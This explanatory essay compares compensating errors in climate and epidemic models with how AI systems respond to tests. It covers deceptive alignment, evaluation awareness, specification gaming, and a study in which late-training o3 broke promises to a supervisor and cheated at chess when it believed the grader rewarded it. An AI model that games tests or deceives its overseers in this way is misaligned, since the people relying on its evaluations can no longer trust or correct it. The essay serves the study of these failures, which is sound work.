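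This strategy, which they call deceptive alignment, benefits an agent only if its objective extends beyond the current round, it has some model of what its trainers are selecting for, and it expects the corrections to stop. A climate model meets none of these conditions. Deceptive alignment is an instance of the adversarial variant of Goodhart's law, with the agent as the adversary.

A system can respond to a test without such a long-term plan. It only has to represent what the test rewards and favour getting the reward. That is a weaker requirement, and researchers can check for it more directly.

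### Equal scores, different behaviour

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data of the same kind as the training data. If those models behave differently in use, a developer cannot tell from the test score which kind of model the procedure has returned.

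Their simplest example is a standard model of an epidemic. Infected people pass on the disease at a rate β and stay infectious for D days on average. Early on, when almost everybody is still susceptible, the number of infections grows at the rate

β − 1/D

The early case counts therefore determine only this difference. D'Amour and colleagues generated data from the model itself, so the equations were exactly right, yet their fits predicted peaks that differed by orders of magnitude. The result depended on the fitting algorithm's starting value of D.

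Two hypothetical parameter choices show how this happens. The largest share of the population infected at one time is 1 − (1 + ln R) / R, where R = β × D.

| | Fit A | Fit B |
|---|---|---|
| Transmission rate β | 0.3 per day | 1.2 per day |
| Infectious period D | 10 days | 1 day |
| Early growth rate | 0.2 per day | 0.2 per day |
| Peak share infected | 30% | 1.5% |

If fit A is correct, fit B contains a pair of compensating errors. Its transmission rate and its recovery rate, 1/D, are both too high by 0.9 per day, so the errors cancel in the early growth. This happens without any structural error, and nobody chose the offset. Epidemiologists address the problem much as careful climate modellers do, by using separate evidence about each part of the model, such as how long patients remain infectious and how often people meet.

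Neural networks have far more adjustable numbers than this model. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of an image classifier that differed only in the random seed, the number that starts the computer's random choices. On the standard test, the copies averaged 75.9% correct, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the images, they averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A copy's score on the standard test did not clearly predict how accurate it would be on damaged images.

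They found the same pattern in a medical system that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. Ten copies of the system differed only in the random starting values for the last stage of training. Their accuracy varied more on photographs from a type of camera that had not appeared in training than on photographs from familiar types, a difference unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.007). The team looked closely at two copies and found that their probabilities were about equally reliable for the four familiar camera types but differed markedly in reliability for the unfamiliar one.

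Underspecification is a different problem from a misleading pattern in the training data. D'Amour and colleagues cite a network for diagnosing skin lesions that relied on the ink marks doctors draw around suspicious lesions. The marks did predict cancer in the training images, so one would expect every well-trained copy of the network to use them. Comparing copies reveals underspecification because their results differ, but it would not reveal a reliance on ink that all the copies shared. Climate modellers face the same limit when they compare several tunings of one set of equations.

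### A failed test does not show a goal

A system can do well in a test and badly afterwards without behaving differently on purpose. For example, the energy imbalance in the climate model CESM2 drops when its historical inputs end, apparently because of added volcanic particles. If a language model changed like this when a test ended, somebody might suspect that it had detected the end of the test.

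Even behaviour that looks like cheating can come from a system without aims. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), a collection of researchers' anecdotes, describes a program-repair algorithm used on faulty sorting software. The test checked whether the numbers in the output were in order. The algorithm found a repair that always returned an empty list, which contains no numbers out of order. The algorithm was searching for programs that passed the test, and it found one that passed without having any aim of its own.

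Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from a Chimp*, raise a similar objection to research on scheming, in which an AI system covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend. They compare this research with attempts to teach language to apes in the 1960s and 1970s. The psychologist Herb Terrace hoped his chimpanzee Nim would learn to talk, until recordings showed him that the trainers had been unknowingly prompting Nim's signs. Summerfield and colleagues argue that studies of scheming often lack a comparable check on simpler explanations. Perfect behaviour is a poor baseline because random errors also make a system fall short of it.

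Summerfield and colleagues give the example of a study in which language models played chess against a strong program. They accept its evidence that OpenAI's o3 tried to cheat, since o3 attempted to rewrite the board in 74% of games. But the study also counted unexpected moves as possible attempts to confuse the opponent, and such moves may just be bad ones. In other studies, researchers gave a model two conflicting instructions and treated its wavering as resistance. Summerfield and colleagues suggest repeating such experiments with a harmless cover story, such as conflicting instructions about which dessert to recommend.

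Their critique is about what a failed test can establish by itself, and the climate examples support them on that point. It does not show that AI systems lack goals, and they do not claim that it does.

### The absence of a goal does not make a test safe

The opposite mistake is to trust a validation because nothing in the system could be trying to deceive anyone. Fit B predicts a far smaller epidemic than fit A, so a health ministry that relied on it could prepare too few hospital beds without anyone having deceived it. CM3w, the version of GFDL's model that best matched past warming, made rain too early, although there was no deception by the model or its builders.

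A system with no goal will not behave differently when somebody is watching, so an auditor can repeat a run and inspect it as closely as necessary. Knowing this justifies some confidence, but repeating a run does not reveal errors that cancel each other out.

### Recognising a test is only half of it

To show that a system responds to a test in order to influence the result, researchers need evidence that it represents the test and that it favours an outcome. The evidence that it represents the test is easy to overestimate. Language models can often distinguish transcripts of tests from ordinary conversations, but Summerfield and colleagues point out that this is different from a model knowing that it is being tested. An image classifier can separate indoor from outdoor scenes without any information about where its own computer is.

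Measurements inside a network can mislead in the same way. Researchers sometimes train a probe, a simple classifier that reads a network's internal activity, to detect whether the network is processing a test. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026) found that such probes may mainly pick up the layout of the questions, because tests tend to share a format. The study used one small model and one kind of probe. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) reports that researchers can recover a genuine signal of context by varying format and context separately.

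Larger models seem to recognise tests less by their format and more by their context. *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026) sorts the cues in models' written reasoning into the form of the task, artificial details such as mock websites, remembered benchmarks, and inferences about why somebody would ask the question. Even a model that recognises a test perfectly may not change its behaviour as a result. To find out, researchers have to change what the test rewards and see whether the model's behaviour follows.

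### Changing what a model believes about its grader

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) ran such an experiment at Apollo Research and OpenAI. They studied versions of o3 from different stages of reinforcement learning, in which a grader scores a model's outputs and the algorithm reinforces what scored well. This training was meant to improve capabilities and included no safety training, so these versions differ from the o3 that OpenAI released.

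The difficulty is that a model that wants to please its grader and a model that does what its developers intend behave identically whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour. The team therefore changed what the model believed about the grader and kept the task the same. The accompanying paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), gives the details:

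1. The team wrote descriptions of fictional worlds in which the grader prefers one thing and another party, such as users or OpenAI's leadership, prefers the opposite.
2. A language model expanded each description into about 4,600 documents, such as news articles, memos and academic papers. The documents said what each party preferred but never showed an AI system acting on it.
3. The team trained one copy of the model on these documents and another copy on a set with the preferences swapped.
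4. Both copies then did the same tasks, and the team compared their behaviour.

The measure is the difference in how often the copies show a behaviour f:

grader gap = rate of f when the grader wants f − rate of f when the grader wants the opposite

In both cases, the other party wants the opposite of what the grader wants. In early trials, the team described only one party's preference, and models inferred that everyone else shared it. For example, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that European law favoured a certain coding style and concluded that the leadership must favour it too. When the two parties want opposite things, following the grader can no longer be mistaken for serving the user.

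The team could have stated the grader's preference in the prompt, but a capable model may take this as a trap. In one example, GPT-5.5 treated the conflict between grader and user as a test and sided with the user.

In the most revealing task, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, but it could complete the coding work only by using that tool.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing the task | Broke it when the grader rewarded honesty | Grader gap |
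|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Both columns had the same supervisor, promise and tool. A second task, which pressured the model to falsify reports to a regulator, gave a similar result. The late version's honesty therefore depended heavily on what it had learned about the grader.

Højmark and colleagues also used harmless choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks, on 14 sets of coding tasks. The average grader gap rose during training. When the documents set users against leadership, or either of them against a fictional European law, the gap changed comparatively little. This comparison is a useful control because if later versions had simply learned the documents better, their response to the other parties should have grown too.

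The team checked the method on models whose leanings it knew. It trained three copies of the open model gpt-oss-120b, one to please users, one to please graders and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the measurement identified the right party for all three. On the other three sets of tasks, it failed for the copy that should have favoured users over the grader, perhaps because that copy had learned its role least well. Redwood Research, another safety organisation, supplied models that it had trained to cheat on coding tests. This kind of training raised the average grader gap for one coding feature from 33 to 86 points in gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 in a second model, Kimi K2.5.

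This is stronger evidence than a failed test because the comparison rules out most of the simpler explanations. It also meets several demands that Summerfield and colleagues had made a year earlier, including control conditions and counts instead of anecdotes. But the upward trend comes from a single training run, the tasks were mostly short, and the extra training on documents may have changed the models in other ways. The team also had to revise its documents many times before the method worked, so a small gap in a new model could mean either that the model's behavior does not depend on its grader or that the model did not learn what the documents said.

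The experiment also does not show that o3 searches through plans. Højmark and colleagues define reward-seeking as the degree to which behaviour depends on beliefs about what the grader rewards, and they treat it as something that can vary between kinds of task. Their definition covers both a model that values approval for its own sake and one that uses approval to protect some other aim. The result establishes that o3 represents the test and prefers one outcome, as the last row of the sorting table requires, but it does not show how the network produces that representation or preference.

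### Two hard cases

Some weather models contain a search. At each time step, they have to find a pressure field that is consistent with the new winds. A numerical solver starts from a guess p and calculates how badly it violates the equations,

r = ‖Lp − b‖

where L stands for the equations and b for the terms already known. It then adjusts p repeatedly until r falls below a set tolerance. Read literally, the definition by Hubinger and colleagues makes the solver an optimizer, because it searches among possible pressure fields for one that scores well on an explicit objective.

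A weather model with such a solver still differs from the late version of o3, because the solver's objective concerns only one set of equations at one moment. That objective does not involve the forecast's score or the people who will judge it, so changing the test would not change the solver's behaviour. If developers set the tolerance too loosely, the solver leaves an error that tuning may later offset, which is an ordinary compensating error. A system with an internal search can therefore respond to a test only if the search's objective bears on the test's result.

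Centres score their forecasts against an analysis, which is an estimate of the state of the atmosphere. The program that produces it is harder to classify, because at many centres it searches for the state that best fits the observations and a short earlier forecast. Scoring against the analysis can make the model look more accurate than it is. If the model is 1 K too cold in a region with few observations, the analysis will be nearly as cold, and the comparison will show little error. But the program minimizes the same misfit whether or not anybody scores the forecast, so the flaw is still in the design of the test.

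The other hard case involves no search but does respond to a test. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* describes an experiment by Charles Ofria on small self-copying computer programs that mutate and compete. He wanted to stop them from evolving to copy themselves faster, so whenever a mutation occurred, he paused the system, measured the mutant's copying rate in a separate test environment, and deleted the mutant if it was faster than its parent. The copying rates stayed constant for a while, then began to rise again.

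Ofria found that he had always used the same inputs in the test environment. Programs that stopped copying themselves when they received those inputs looked harmless and survived the test, but could still copy themselves quickly everywhere else. When he gave the test the same random inputs as the normal environment, programs evolved that only sometimes performed the tasks that sped up their copying. A program that performed them half the time had a 50% chance of passing the test. He solved the problem by tracking copying rates along each line of descent in the normal environment.

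The programs seem to play dead when tested because selection had favoured a fixed response to certain inputs, and that response affected the test's result. Nothing in the account suggests that they searched for a strategy or represented the test's purpose. The sorting table should therefore be amended to show that a system can defeat a test by behaving differently during it, without any internal goal. This requires only an input that distinguishes the test from other conditions and a process that selects on the result.

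Language models can have such habits too. In the appendix to their shorter account, Højmark and colleagues give the example of a model that always marks difficult software tests to be skipped, without reasoning about reward.

Two changes to a test can help distinguish a habit from a response to the grader. If the tester removes the telltale inputs, a habit tied to them should disappear, as it did when Ofria randomized the inputs in his test. If the tester keeps the inputs but changes what the system has learned about the reward, a fixed habit should stay the same, while a system like the late version of o3 should change its behaviour. Ofria's programs would have kept playing dead even if he had started to reward fast copying, at least until selection produced new ones.

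A tuned climate model would need similar conditions to develop this behaviour. For example, if modellers let a cloud parameter vary freely from year to year, tuning could give it values that work well only in the years with satellite data. Keeping parameters fixed throughout a run prevents this, but errors can still compensate for one another.

### Whether the line is one of degree

These cases suggest the objection that no sharp line separates systems with goals from systems without them. Hubinger acknowledged in an interview on the podcast AXRP (2021) that optimization is notoriously difficult to define. He and his colleagues chose a definition based on how a system works. The philosopher Daniel Dennett instead attributes goals to a system when doing so is a good way to predict its behaviour.

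*Is the term mesa optimizer too narrow?*, a forum post, argues that the mechanistic definition of a mesa optimizer misses the point. It imagines a maze-running network that has learned to head for the nearest key, because keys usually led to a reward in training. The network could do this with a simple rule, such as following the wall until a key comes into view. It would still chase keys in a new maze where they were useless, just as a network that planned its route would. The post adds that people also rarely search through options explicitly.

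Hubinger and colleagues themselves describe optimization as work that training and the trained system can share in any proportion. They measure it in bits, where one bit halves the number of remaining options. Suppose that training can supply P bits in total and that the system will face N kinds of task, each of which needs its own strategy. Producing a system that contributes x bits of search while it runs uses up f(x) of the training. Each task then receives

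(P − f(x)) / N + x

bits. Take P = 1,000, and suppose that a search worth 10 bits costs 200 to produce. With 10 kinds of task, training alone supplies 100 bits to each, and adding the search reduces this to 90. With 100 kinds of task, training alone supplies 10 bits and the combination 18. This is only a toy model, but it suggests that internal search becomes more likely as tasks become more varied, with no natural point at which a system turns into an optimizer.

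A commenter on the forum post agrees that the amount of search varies but argues that the distinction still matters, using the example of three prisoners. Alice thinks only about escape. Carol would walk through an open door but never plans to. Bob behaves like Carol for 23 hours a day and spends the other hour working on an escape. If the prison has five barriers that each work 90% of the time, the chance that all five happen to be open for Carol is 1 in 100,000. Bob will look for a way to make all five fail together, so for the guards he is much more like Alice.

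If a faulty model has a 20% chance of passing each of five unrelated tests, its chance of passing them all is 0.2⁵, or about 1 in 3,000. A system that recognises tests and aims to pass them may pass all five. Adding tests therefore guards well against accidental passes but poorly against a system that responds to being tested. It protects climate modellers less than the calculation suggests, because their tests are often related.

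The reply is convincing about the consequences, but it does not show that explicit search is the right criterion. The key-chasing network and Ofria's programs cause trouble without explicit search, while the pressure solver searches constantly and causes no trouble of this kind. It is more useful for a tester to ask how much a system's behaviour depends on the presence of a test, and how much it depends on what the test rewards. In the promise experiment, the grader gap grew from 16 points early in o3's training to 78 points late in it, and a tester can act on that difference without deciding when a goal appeared.
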